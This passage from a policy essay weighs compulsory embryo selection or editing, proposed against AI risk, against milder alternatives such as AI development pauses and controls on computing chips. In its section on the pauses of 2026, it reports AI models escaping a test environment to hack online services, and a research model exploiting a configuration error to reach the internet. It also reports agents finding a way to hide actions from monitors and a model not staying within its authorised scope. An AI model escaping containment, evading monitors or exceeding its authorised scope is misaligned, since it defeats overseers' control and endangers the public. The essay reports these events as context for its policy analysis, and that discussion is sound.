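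The table rates the three policies on Alexy's scale of minor, moderate and serious interference. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Right or interest | Permitting | Subsidising or promoting | Requiring, or penalising refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing whether and how to have children | None | None to moderate, depending on the pressure | Serious |
| Bodily integrity | None, if the patient consents | None to moderate, depending on the pressure | Serious, mostly for women |
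| The future child's interests | Minor for selection, possibly serious for editing | The same for each child, but more children | The same for each child, but most children |
| Equality | Moderate, if only rich parents can pay | Minor, if everyone can have the subsidy | Moderate, or serious if the law singles out a group |

### What compulsion would demand of parents

In *Contagious Disease and Self-Defence*, Wilkinson (2007) suggests judging how restrictive a public health measure is by how invasive it is, how long it lasts and how many people it affects. A law that made every couple conceive through IVF and implant the embryo with the highest score for intelligence would rank high on all three.

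The medical burden falls mainly on women, since men usually provide only a sperm sample. Before egg retrieval, a woman injects hormones for about ten days so that many eggs ripen at once. A doctor then draws the eggs out with a needle through the vaginal wall, usually under sedation. Most women recover quickly, but the drugs can overstimulate the ovaries, and a few patients need hospital treatment. Many women go through more than one round. If clinics could grow eggs from skin or blood cells, women would avoid the retrieval, but a doctor would still have to place the embryo in the womb.

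Such a law would also affect whether people have children at all. IVF often fails, so some couples who could have conceived without it would remain childless. Couples whose religion forbids discarding embryos would have to break the law or give up having children. The state would need to decide what to do about a woman who became pregnant without going to a clinic. A fine would penalise her for having a child, and a forced abortion would be among the gravest violations of her rights a state could commit.

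A narrower law might apply only to parents who were already using IVF, and require them to choose the embryo with the highest score. They would not need an extra egg retrieval, but the state would still override their choice of embryo. The law would also produce far fewer enhanced children.

States sometimes compel medical treatment, and Wilkinson gives a theory of when they may, which starts from self-defence. A person may use force against an attacker, and a third party may help. When a state isolates someone with a dangerous infection, it acts as a third party defending the people they might infect. Self-defence permits harsher treatment than an appeal to the general good. For example, Wilkinson thinks a state may not remove part of a healthy man's liver to save a stranger, even if the risk to the man is small, but someone facing a murderous attack may injure the attacker at least that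 badly.

A general quarantine confines many people who are not contagious. Wilkinson calls them innocent bystanders and concludes that self-defence does not justify compelling them. Parents who conceive in the ordinary way do nothing to bring about an AI catastrophe, so under a compulsory enhancement law every parent would be a bystander. The people who build the AI create the danger. Wilkinson was writing about disease and leaves aside the regulation of business, but his reasoning suggests that a state would need a stronger justification for compelling parents than for restraining AI companies.

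A defender of compulsion could reply that an AI catastrophe would kill the parents and their children too. Wilkinson allows that a state may override rights when the good it does considerably outweighs the harm, and saving everyone now alive would surely qualify. But before this final balancing of good against harm, the state would have to show that it could not achieve the same good without compelling parents.

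### The child and everyone else

Selection and editing raise different questions about the child. Selection changes nobody's genes. The child could have been born without it, and she would not exist if her parents had picked another embryo, so it is hard to say that the choice wronged her. Editing can introduce mistakes into every cell of a child's body, and she can pass them to her descendants. *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), a follow-up to a study by the US National Academies, recommended that nobody attempt a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists could reliably make precise changes without unwanted ones, which they could not do at the time.

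An enhancement programme aimed at AI risk could also restrict the resulting children's freedom to decide what to do with their lives. Its purpose would be to produce people who work on AI safety, but few of today's most able people choose that work. A state that had made a great effort to bring such children into existence might therefore be tempted to direct their schooling and careers. It would have to justify that interference separately from the enhancement itself.

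Equality is a concern even when every parent has a free choice. In the National Academies' *With Stringent Oversight, Heritable Human Genome Editing Could Be Allowed* (2017), the bioethicist Alta Charo asked whether enhancement would be fair "if available only to some people." A subsidy open to everyone would therefore treat people more equally than permission alone, but it would do less to address stigma. In the discussion under *New cause area* (2026), which Benson-Tilsen posted as TsviBT, a critic imagined that Bulgaria embraced enhancement while Romania banned it. Based on history, the critic thought Bulgarians would probably come to see Romanians as inferior and treat them accordingly. Benson-Tilsen replied that enhanced children would vary so much that no clear line would separate them from others, though he said he had not investigated this worry.

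His reply is plausible for the small gains that embryo selection offers now. It is less convincing for the advocates' goal of creating many people far beyond today's ability range, who would be easy to tell apart from everyone else.

### When a subsidy becomes pressure

In Israel, according to Mother Jones, the state pays for a family's IVF and genetic tests until two children have been born. The main purpose is to prevent Tay-Sachs, a fatal inherited disease. Couples who decline lose nothing they had before. An intelligence programme on the same terms would not burden parents' rights, so the necessity test would not apply.

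A state could spend the same money in a more coercive way. It might pay child benefit only to parents who had selected an embryo, or reserve places at good schools for enhanced children. Parents who refused would then lose something that other families receive and that they would otherwise have had, even if the state called the policy a reward instead of a penalty.

Large cash payments are harder to classify. A poor couple offered $100,000 to use IVF can refuse and be no worse off, but the offer would lead some women to accept a medical procedure they did not want. Most people think it is acceptable to pay volunteers in drug trials, so payment alone probably does not count as interference. The case for applying the test is stronger when the payment is larger and the people who need it are poorer.

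Subsidies can also come with conditions. Riccardo Zucco, a commenter on Benson-Tilsen's post, proposed that a charity offer free cognitive enhancement only to people who also accepted a "moral/character upgrade". He called this a "soft requirement" and admitted that it raised hard questions about who defines moral improvement. If a state imposed the condition, it would use parents' wish for one trait to influence their choice of another, and parents who could not afford a private clinic would find it hard to refuse.

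Publicity campaigns affect parents less directly. A commenter on *Request use epilogenics instead of eugenics* feared a future in which a teacher is disgusted that a disabled pupil's parents did not deselect him. The commenter thought there has historically been no clear line between enabling, encouraging and enforcing genetic choices. Courts would find it hard to treat a teacher's contempt as state interference, but could do so more easily if the state ran the campaign and then let schools or health insurers act on it.

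### What advocates say about coercion

The leading advocates of enhancement as a response to AI risk reject compulsion. Benson-Tilsen also opposes subsidies aimed at particular kinds of parent, writing in his 2026 post that he is "against eugenic policies such as paying certain types of people to have kids". He avoids the word "enhancement" because he thinks it assumes an agreed idea of what is better. *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics*, an essay from his Berkeley Genomics Project, describes an outlook that "abhors the centralization of genomic choice-making". Kian Sadeghi, the founder of Nucleus, likewise told Mother Jones that the choice belongs to parents because "There's no universal ideal".

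Philosophers call this position "liberal" eugenics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts it, as an approach that relies on parents' free choice and a plurality of values, with the "authoritarian" eugenics of past state programmes. Benson-Tilsen would object to the word "eugenics", since he presents his view as the opposite of eugenics.

Critics doubt that advocates could keep the technology voluntary. One told Benson-Tilsen, "The problem is that you aren't in charge of society", and added that voters or dictators would decide how to use it. Benson-Tilsen agreed that he would not be in charge and said this was why people should work out in advance how society ought to approach it. He also wants a liberal, diverse democracy to develop it first. His answer shows that he does not want compulsion but gives little assurance about what a frightened government would do.

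A few academics defend a role for the state. BioEdge's *In defence of state-mandated eugenics* reports that the sociologist Tim Fowler has defended hypothetical state-run programmes in a world where enhancements are cheap and widely available. He argues that leaving such decisions to parents could itself be unethical. His argument, as BioEdge describes it, does not depend on an emergency.

### Sterilising a chicken thief

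The closest American precedent for reviewing state control of reproduction is the Supreme Court's *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942). Oklahoma passed a law in 1935 to sterilise "habitual criminals", meaning people with at least three convictions for felonies "involving moral turpitude". Skinner had one conviction for stealing chickens and two for armed robbery. The jury had to decide only whether a vasectomy would harm his general health. It found that the operation would not, and Oklahoma's highest court upheld the sterilisation order by five votes to four.

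The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision because the law treated similar criminals differently, violating the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Oklahoma exempted embezzlers, so a stranger who took more than $20 from a shop's till three times could face sterilisation, while a clerk who took the same sum could not, however often he did it. Oklahoma did not try to show that thieves pass on some criminal trait that embezzlers lack.

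In Skinner v. Oklahoma, Justice Douglas called procreation "one of the basic civil rights of man" and said that a sterilisation law required "strict scrutiny" of the way it classified people. Strict scrutiny came to include a search for less restrictive means only in later American cases. The Court in Skinner did not ask whether prison, supervision or anything else would protect the public as well as sterilisation. It also did not rule on the objections that the science was poor and the punishment cruel.

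The Court's reasoning therefore offers limited help to opponents of compulsory enhancement. Douglas left open whether Oklahoma could repair its law by enlarging or narrowing the class of criminals it covered. A law that required every parent to use embryo selection would not have the fault he identified. The Court also distinguished *Buck v. Bell* rather than overruling it. That 1927 decision had allowed Virginia to sterilise people in state institutions whom the state classed as "feeble-minded".

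Chief Justice Stone's separate opinion is more useful because its reasoning is close to the least restrictive means test. He thought Oklahoma could treat different crimes differently, but objected that Skinner had no chance to show that his criminal tendencies were not heritable. Stone added that a state sacrifices no legitimate aim by having to use a fair procedure. A hearing would have served Oklahoma's stated aim just as well and spared people from pointless operations. Under a compulsory selection law, a couple could similarly ask for a chance to show that their embryos had nearly identical scores, so forcing them to implant the highest-scoring one would achieve almost nothing.

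A state could argue that Skinner does not apply, because sterilisation prevents people from having children and enhancement does not. This distinction is real, except for couples who could conceive naturally but not through IVF. Karst, in *Skinner v. Oklahoma 315 U.S. 535 (1942)*, regards the case as an early precedent for the constitutional right of privacy in reproductive matters. That right has been less secure since the Supreme Court withdrew constitutional protection for abortion in 2022. Skinner is good authority for a challenge to compulsory enhancement because it treats reproduction as a basic right, but it does not settle how a court should compare a burden on that right with the alternatives.

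### The law on heritable editing in 2026

In much of Europe, the ban on starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo comes from the Council of Europe's *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997), often called the Oviedo Convention. Article 13 allows changes to the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if the aim is not to alter the genome of any descendants. A committee reviewed the article after new editing methods arrived and kept it unchanged. The Council of Europe's *Conclusions of the re-examination process of Article 13* (2022) clarified that "disease" has its recognised medical meaning and that clinics may not use edited embryos for procreation. Editing to raise intelligence would therefore break the rule both because of its purpose and because descendants would inherit the change.

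Agence Europe's *Council of Europe adopts new Strategic Plan for Human Rights* reports that the Council has since adopted a plan for 2026 to 2030 that includes stronger implementation of the Convention. The United Kingdom and Germany have not joined the Convention, but the Center for Genetics and Society's *European Convention Continues to Ban Germline Editing* reports that both ban heritable editing in their own laws.

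The United States restricts editing through its budget. A clinical trial of edited embryos would need an exemption from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In a spending bill for 2016, Congress barred the FDA from using its funds to acknowledge applications for such trials. The bill also treated any application as never received, so the exemption could not take effect. Congress has to renew such a restriction in later spending bills. Another budget provision, the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, generally bars federal money for embryo research, though researchers may use private and some state funds. In the spring of 2026, Mother Jones still listed the United States among the countries that prohibit reproductive editing.

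China's position may be changing. New regulations in 2025, quoted in Mother Jones, opened the way to "manipulating human reproductive cells" under the supervision of the national health department. The magazine still describes reproductive editing as prohibited in China. He Jiankui, who has returned to embryo research and is not a neutral forecaster, predicts that both China and the United States will soon allow it.

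Embryo selection faces fewer legal obstacles than editing. Article 13 covers changes to a genome, so it does not cover choosing among unaltered embryos. Article 12 limits genetic tests for disease to health purposes, but it does not clearly cover intelligence scores, which do not predict a disease. National laws can be stricter, though in the United States Nucleus sells such scores openly. A government might therefore need only a new law to make selection compulsory, while in most countries it would have to repeal a ban before it could make editing compulsory.

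### When the ban has to pass the test

The legal scholar John Robertson argued that people should be free to use reproductive technology to have a child with particular traits unless the state has very good reasons to stop them. Fox (2018), in *Privatizing procreative liberty in the shadow of eugenics*, describes this as the most controversial application of Robertson's theory of procreative liberty. If Robertson is right, a ban on enhancement by willing parents burdens a right. The ban then becomes M in the least restrictive means test, and the state must show that no milder measure would protect children and society equally well.

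Some defenders of parental choice go further. *The principle of genomic liberty*, another essay from Benson-Tilsen's project, proposes that the law protect parents' freedom to choose their children's genomes. Reason's *Government-Enforced Eugenics Is Always Wrong* argues that officials should never tell parents "what sorts of children they may or may not bear", so it condemns both compulsion and prohibition. Taken literally, that rule would stop a government from forbidding even a procedure likely to injure the child. Robertson's version is more defensible because it allows restrictions when there are very good reasons for them.

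Compulsion and prohibition are also less alike than Reason suggests. If the state forces a woman to use IVF, she has to undergo injections and surgery. A ban on editing imposes no procedure, and parents can still have children in the usual way. A person could therefore regard compulsion as a serious violation and a ban as a moderate one, or as none at all if the right to have children does not include a right to choose their traits. Much of the dispute over bans depends on whether it does, and Skinner does not settle this because the case concerned Oklahoma's attempt to stop a man from having any children.

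If a ban does need justification, strict regulation is the obvious milder alternative. The National Academies' *Human Genome Editing* (2017) proposed allowing trials of heritable editing only for serious disease, under conditions that included independent oversight, good evidence on risks and benefits, and follow-up over several generations. The committee recommended against any trials for enhancement at that time. It also conceded that if regulators could not prevent editing from spreading to other uses, heritable editing should not go ahead.

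In *Reproductive genome editing and the U.S. National Academies Report*, Lowthorp and Darnovsky (2017) think regulators would fail to enforce the line between therapy and enhancement because it is too blurred, whereas the line between heritable and non-heritable changes is clear. They also object that the committee dropped an earlier commitment to wait for "broad societal consensus". Their organisation, the Center for Genetics and Society, predicts that permitting reproductive genome editing for any purpose would lead to a market-based eugenics that worsens discrimination and inequality. In terms of the test, they deny that regulation would be as effective as a ban.

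A ban on editing easily passes the test at present, since regulation cannot make an unsafe procedure safe. A ban on selecting embryos for intelligence would be harder to defend. If the concern is that parents pay thousands of dollars for a small and uncertain gain, the state could make companies publish the expected gain and its margin of error. If the concern is unequal access, it could subsidise the service. Neither measure would do much about a third concern, raised by the National Academies, that even purely voluntary choices might together make society less accepting of disability.

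### He Jiankui and "reasonable alternatives"

The National Academies' conditions for a trial of heritable editing included "the absence of reasonable alternatives". He Jiankui's experiment, announced in 2018, shows how such a condition works. It produced twin girls whose father had HIV and whose mother did not. He Jiankui deleted part of the CCR5 gene, which makes a protein that HIV uses to enter cells, and claimed that this made the girls immune. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

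Critics pointed out that doctors could already prevent a father from passing on HIV by washing his sperm, which separates the sperm cells from the fluid that carries the virus. He Jiankui's team also washed the sperm. If the aim was to have children without HIV, washing achieved it without the risks of editing, so the experiment failed the condition.

He Jiankui could answer that he wanted to protect the girls from infection for life, which sperm washing does not do. But as adults, the girls could decide for themselves whether to use condoms or preventive drugs. If he defined his aim more narrowly, as having children with genetic resistance to HIV, only editing would achieve it, but he would then be including his chosen means in the aim. The experiment also broke other conditions set by the National Academies, which wanted scientists to edit only genes known to cause or strongly predispose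 people to a serious disease, and to convert them to common, healthy versions. He Jiankui disabled part of a healthy gene.

The committee did not define "reasonable". For most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease, the alternative to editing is to test their embryos and implant an unaffected one. At the launch of the study, Lowthorp asked whether a person who objected morally to embryo testing would meet the condition. Robin Lovell-Badge, a member of the committee, replied that they would. Lowthorp and Darnovsky regard this as a serious loophole, because a person's belief could then make an effective alternative count as unavailable.

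The loophole would matter more if a state could use it. A couple's moral objection deserves some weight because the alternative would require them to act against their consciences in a decision about their own family. A government has no comparable claim. If it required parents to enhance their children because of the danger from AI, it could not treat a pause in AI development as unavailable merely because it objected to regulating AI companies.

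## Pausing AI development

A state that compelled enhancement to protect people from AI would have to explain why it had not stopped companies from building the AI. A pause is a temporary halt or deliberate slowing of work on the most capable ("frontier") AI models. In 2026 people used the word for both an eleven-day halt in training at one company and a treaty lasting many years, so anyone who proposes a pause as the less restrictive alternative has to say which kind they mean.

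### Who stops, and who can restart

A company can pause on its own. It may postpone one training run, stop training all its best models, or keep training but withhold a release. Its managers decide both when to pause and when to resume. Rivals continue their work, so the pause can last only as long as the company is willing to fall behind.

In a coordinated slowdown, the leading companies accept a common limit, such as a cap on the computing power they put into AI research or a waiting period before they can use a new model to help build the next one. Each company gives up less than it would by slowing alone, because the limit binds its rivals too. But any company can leave the agreement and speed up again, which gives the others a reason to follow. Competition law may also obstruct such an agreement, since it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

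A legal halt forbids certain kinds of training or research and punishes anyone who continues. Companies cannot restart until the legislature or a regulator lets them, so the halt could last for decades if voters kept supporting it. But it binds only developers within the country's jurisdiction. A worldwide halt would need a treaty and would probably collapse if a major signatory withdrew.

A state can encourage companies to pause AI development, but it can compel a pause only through law. The pauses of 2026 were all voluntary.

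### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI then stopped some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI held off longer on its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

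OpenAI had a second reason for caution. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. OpenAI had already slowed Astra's release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that this may have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing one of its models for such a reason. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes how the company used the time to isolate its training systems, expand monitoring and strengthen alignment training. It restarted the large run on August 28.

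About three weeks later, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and using them internally. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that during the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems, and some found software flaws that let them reach the live internet. The company repaired the flaws before resuming on October 1.

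Outsiders could not fully confirm that the repairs were good enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that, in a pilot review earlier in the year, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

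OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Withholding a release protects the public from that model but does not necessarily stop the company from training a more capable one.

Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, was slower to act. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic insisted in August that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. At the end of that month, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had paused for several weeks its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks.

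In November Anthropic went further and delayed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a very large body of data. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that no security incident prompted the delay, and that the company moved more than 100 employees from capabilities to alignment and security. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues during the delay, which Anthropic may extend if it is not satisfied with its security by January.

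A sceptical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its work is good enough. Meanwhile, the company kept releasing products. The post still accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because the prospectus for its stock market listing also mentioned a delay of more than a month, and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. The delay is probably real, as the post concludes, but a court would have only the company's word for its length.

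These pauses are better evidence that AI development can be paused than opponents of enhancement could have offered a year earlier. Two leading developers stopped valuable work for safety reasons while preparing to sell shares to the public, and neither collapsed. But each stopped only part of its work, for weeks, and decided for itself when to resume. The pauses show that a short pause by one company is an available alternative, but they are weak evidence that a long halt by all companies is available too.

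### Calls for everyone to slow down

Many people inside the companies want something broader. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. The letter did not ask for an immediate pause. It said that governments and companies may need the option to buy time, but that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to do so, and that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

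In September, Anthropic's chief executive gave two reasons for slowing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown how a swarm of agents could go wrong. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, that democratic governments and companies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that those governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment.

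Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI endorsed the idea, though commentators asked whether the companies were pursuing safety or a strategic retreat (EconoTimes, *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, 2026).

By late November, Amodei wanted laws that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and let the government block dangerous training as well as dangerous releases (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to improve the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely.

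Two replies challenged Amodei on this. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland, an AI Futures forecaster, wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume, as slowly as possible, only if negotiation failed and China seemed determined to race. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the argument about authoritarian states applies only to a pause that leaves them out. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined.

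Mowshowitz's question distinguishes two objections to a pause that courts would treat differently. If a pause is infeasible, it is not an available alternative, and courts would leave it out of the comparison. If it is feasible but undesirable, the state must still show that it would burden rights at least as much as compelled enhancement, or that it would work less well.

People can support both enhancement and a pause. Benson-Tilsen, for example, calls work towards a pause, stop or ban on AGI progress a top priority, but he also wants people to prepare for what comes after it.

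### Promises withdrawn and governments that refuse

Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, as Axios notes, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. Under the new version, 3.0, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company still delayed a training run nine months later, so a developer may pause without a promise. But nobody can hold it to a promise it has withdrawn, and a state that relied on company pauses would depend on decisions the companies could reverse.

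The U.S. government has been unwilling to replace those decisions with law. After meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in September, President Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he opposed any global regulation that could control or restrain AI. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control. But China's position is less clear because it has also called the American companies' proposals a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

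*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the U.S. and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Before the Shenzhen meeting, U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as adding that the countries' interests "will not always coincide".

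The main result Bessent reported afterwards was an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims more broadly that the leaders agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety, but this claim deserves caution because Trump rejected global regulation on the same day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes continuing disputes over American restrictions on advanced chips. None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI. They might make a later limit easier to negotiate, though an expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks negotiating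 one could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties.

Whether these obstacles make a pause unavailable depends on which state is defending the enhancement programme. The United States could not rely on its own opposition to a pause, because its government could change that policy. It could more plausibly cite China's choices, which it does not control. A small country with no frontier developers would have the best claim that a pause is beyond its control, because it has no frontier training to halt and could not force the great powers to agree. It could still press for a treaty, and a court might ask whether it had tried to do so before compelling its own citizens to use IVF.

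### How much safety a pause would buy

Short pauses delay dangerous AI by less than their own length. Lifland's group has modelled Anthropic's measures, and its median estimate is that a six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research and development continue meanwhile. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Waiting periods do more if companies keep to them throughout:

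| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates are very uncertain, and the second row is based on the generous assumption that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

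To give a sense of the scale, I calculated the next table from the timing model used earlier for enhancement. It assumes a hazard of 5% a year, a solution in year 50, and continued work on the solution during the halt.

| Halt to AI development | Chance of survival | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 0 |
| Six weeks, with full compliance | 7.7% | +0.05 |
| One year, with full compliance | 8.1% | +0.4 |
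| Ten years, with full compliance | 12.9% | +5.2 |
| Ten years, but half the hazard remains | 10.0% | +2.3 |
| Ten years, then five years at double the hazard | 9.8% | +2.1 |
| Ten years, then ten years at double the hazard | 7.5% | −0.2 |

Half the hazard might remain because a country stays outside the agreement or a signatory cheats. It might also remain because governments can stop research in large data centres but, as Benson-Tilsen fears, cannot stop theoretical research.

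The last two rows describe a rush when the halt ends. Companies could spend the halt buying chips and refining their methods, then begin much larger training runs as soon as the law allowed. In the model, a rush at double the hazard cancels the whole gain if it lasts as long as the halt did. The chance of surviving one year at hazard 2h is 1 − 2h, which is slightly less than (1 − h)², the chance of surviving two years at hazard h. A government could reduce this danger by lifting the restrictions in stages, but it would need to keep enforcing them after the halt formally ended.

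The table also leaves out any improvement in alignment during the halt, which is Amodei's main reason for wanting one. If an extra year let researchers make the first AGI much less likely to be fatal, the benefit could be far larger than the 0.4 points from delay alone.

A ten-year global halt would match an enhancement programme that brought the solution forward by ten years. Opponents of compulsion can argue from a much shorter halt than opponents of enhancement itself, because they only have to match what compulsion adds to a voluntary programme. In the earlier example, compulsion brought the solution forward by one year, which added about 0.6 points. One hazard-free year alongside the voluntary programme would add the same. The one-year difference is invented, and if compulsion brought the solution forward by five years, the halt would have to last five. The halt would also have to bind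 every serious developer, and the pauses of 2026 fall well short of that.

### Researchers, investors and patients

A pause would also burden rights. Many legal systems protect research and business to some degree, and the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights covers both. A pause would stop scientists from doing work they trained for years to do, and companies from selling better products. Some employees would lose their jobs, and shareholders could lose a lot of money. Anthropic alone raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to UA.News.

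Many people would still rank these burdens below compelled reproduction. A halt on frontier training does not require anyone to undergo injections, surgery or pregnancy. Researchers can work on existing models or in other fields, and the state can compensate employees and investors, whereas money would not undo a forced medical procedure. Governments already forbid companies from selling untested drugs or running unlicensed nuclear reactors, and few people see those rules as serious violations of rights. AI developers, unlike parents, also create the danger. On Alexy's scale, a halt of a year or two on the largest training runs would probably count as a minor or moderate interference with rights, and compelled reproduction as a serious one.

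Investors may not mind a very short pause. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning that its six-week delay made headlines. Tech Trenches warns that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise does not measure what investors thought of the delay. Still, it suggests that six weeks did not alarm them.

Patients could have a stronger complaint than shareholders. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year, most of them from disease, so if he is right, even one year's delay could result in millions more deaths. He runs a company that sells AI, and his forecast may be far too optimistic. Doctors and scientists could also keep using existing models during a halt on new ones. But the burden of a pause depends partly on how many people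 it affects, and patients should be counted even though nobody can yet name them.

It is unclear whether lost cures legally count as a burden on rights. Most constitutions give people no right to a medicine that nobody has invented. A court might therefore treat the delay as a disadvantage of the halt and consider it at final balancing. But a law that prevents people from looking for a cure does more than fail to provide one. If courts found that such a law interferes with the right to life or health, a long halt could rank as a serious restriction.

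### When a halt becomes severe

The measures needed to enforce a long global halt strengthen the case against it. To stop theoretical research on AGI, governments might have to monitor scientists, censor papers and imprison people for experiments on ordinary computers. They might also need sanctions, or even force, against countries that refused to join. Such a halt would restrict billions of people who had no part in creating the danger, including people in poor countries who hoped to benefit from cheaper medicine and education. It could also last for decades, because nobody knows when alignment researchers will succeed. Governments would find such emergency powers hard to give up, and an authoritarian government might welcome them.

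Opponents of enhancement cannot assume that a pause would be as effective as a strict halt and as light a burden as a loose one. A ban on very large training runs would interfere little with most people's lives, but theoretical research would continue and the hazard would remain. A ban on all AGI research might come closer to providing ten years without the hazard, but it would require surveillance and censorship.

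Some people might prefer compulsory embryo selection to permanent policing of research, especially if the law applied only to parents who were already using IVF. That preference is not absurd, although a woman whom the state forced to undergo egg retrieval would have good reason to reject it. The most defensible alternative to a compulsory programme is probably a halt of a few years on the largest training runs, with an expiry date and a legislative vote before each renewal. It would burden people much less than compelled reproduction, but its defenders would have to show that the data centres it closed had caused most of the danger.

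## Controlling access to computing power

Compute governance means rules on the chips and data centres needed to train and run advanced AI. Such rules could help enforce a pause on the largest training runs, because tracking chips is the most practical way to find out who is still training. Some of these rules are much less restrictive than a pause, and governments have already adopted two of them.

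### Why chips are easier to control than ideas or people

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why access to computing power can be controlled. Large-scale training is easy to detect because it takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power. Whoever holds a chip can stop other people from using it. Officials can count chips and measure their speed. The supply also depends on very few companies. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the lithography machines used for the most advanced chips. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre AI chips.

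Algorithms are much harder to control than computing power, because anyone can easily copy a published method. In the 1970s, the U.S. government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. People are even harder to control, and Sastry and colleagues write that privacy and freedom of association and thought "rightly" limit what governments may do to control talent.

A compulsory enhancement programme would try to increase the supply of talent by controlling reproduction, which most legal systems protect more strongly than trade in chips. Compute governance restricts chips, so it burdens rights only through its effects on the people who make, own and use them.

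The concentrated supply also gives a few countries without frontier developers a way to slow AI development. The Netherlands, for example, could withhold ASML's machines.

### The tools already in force

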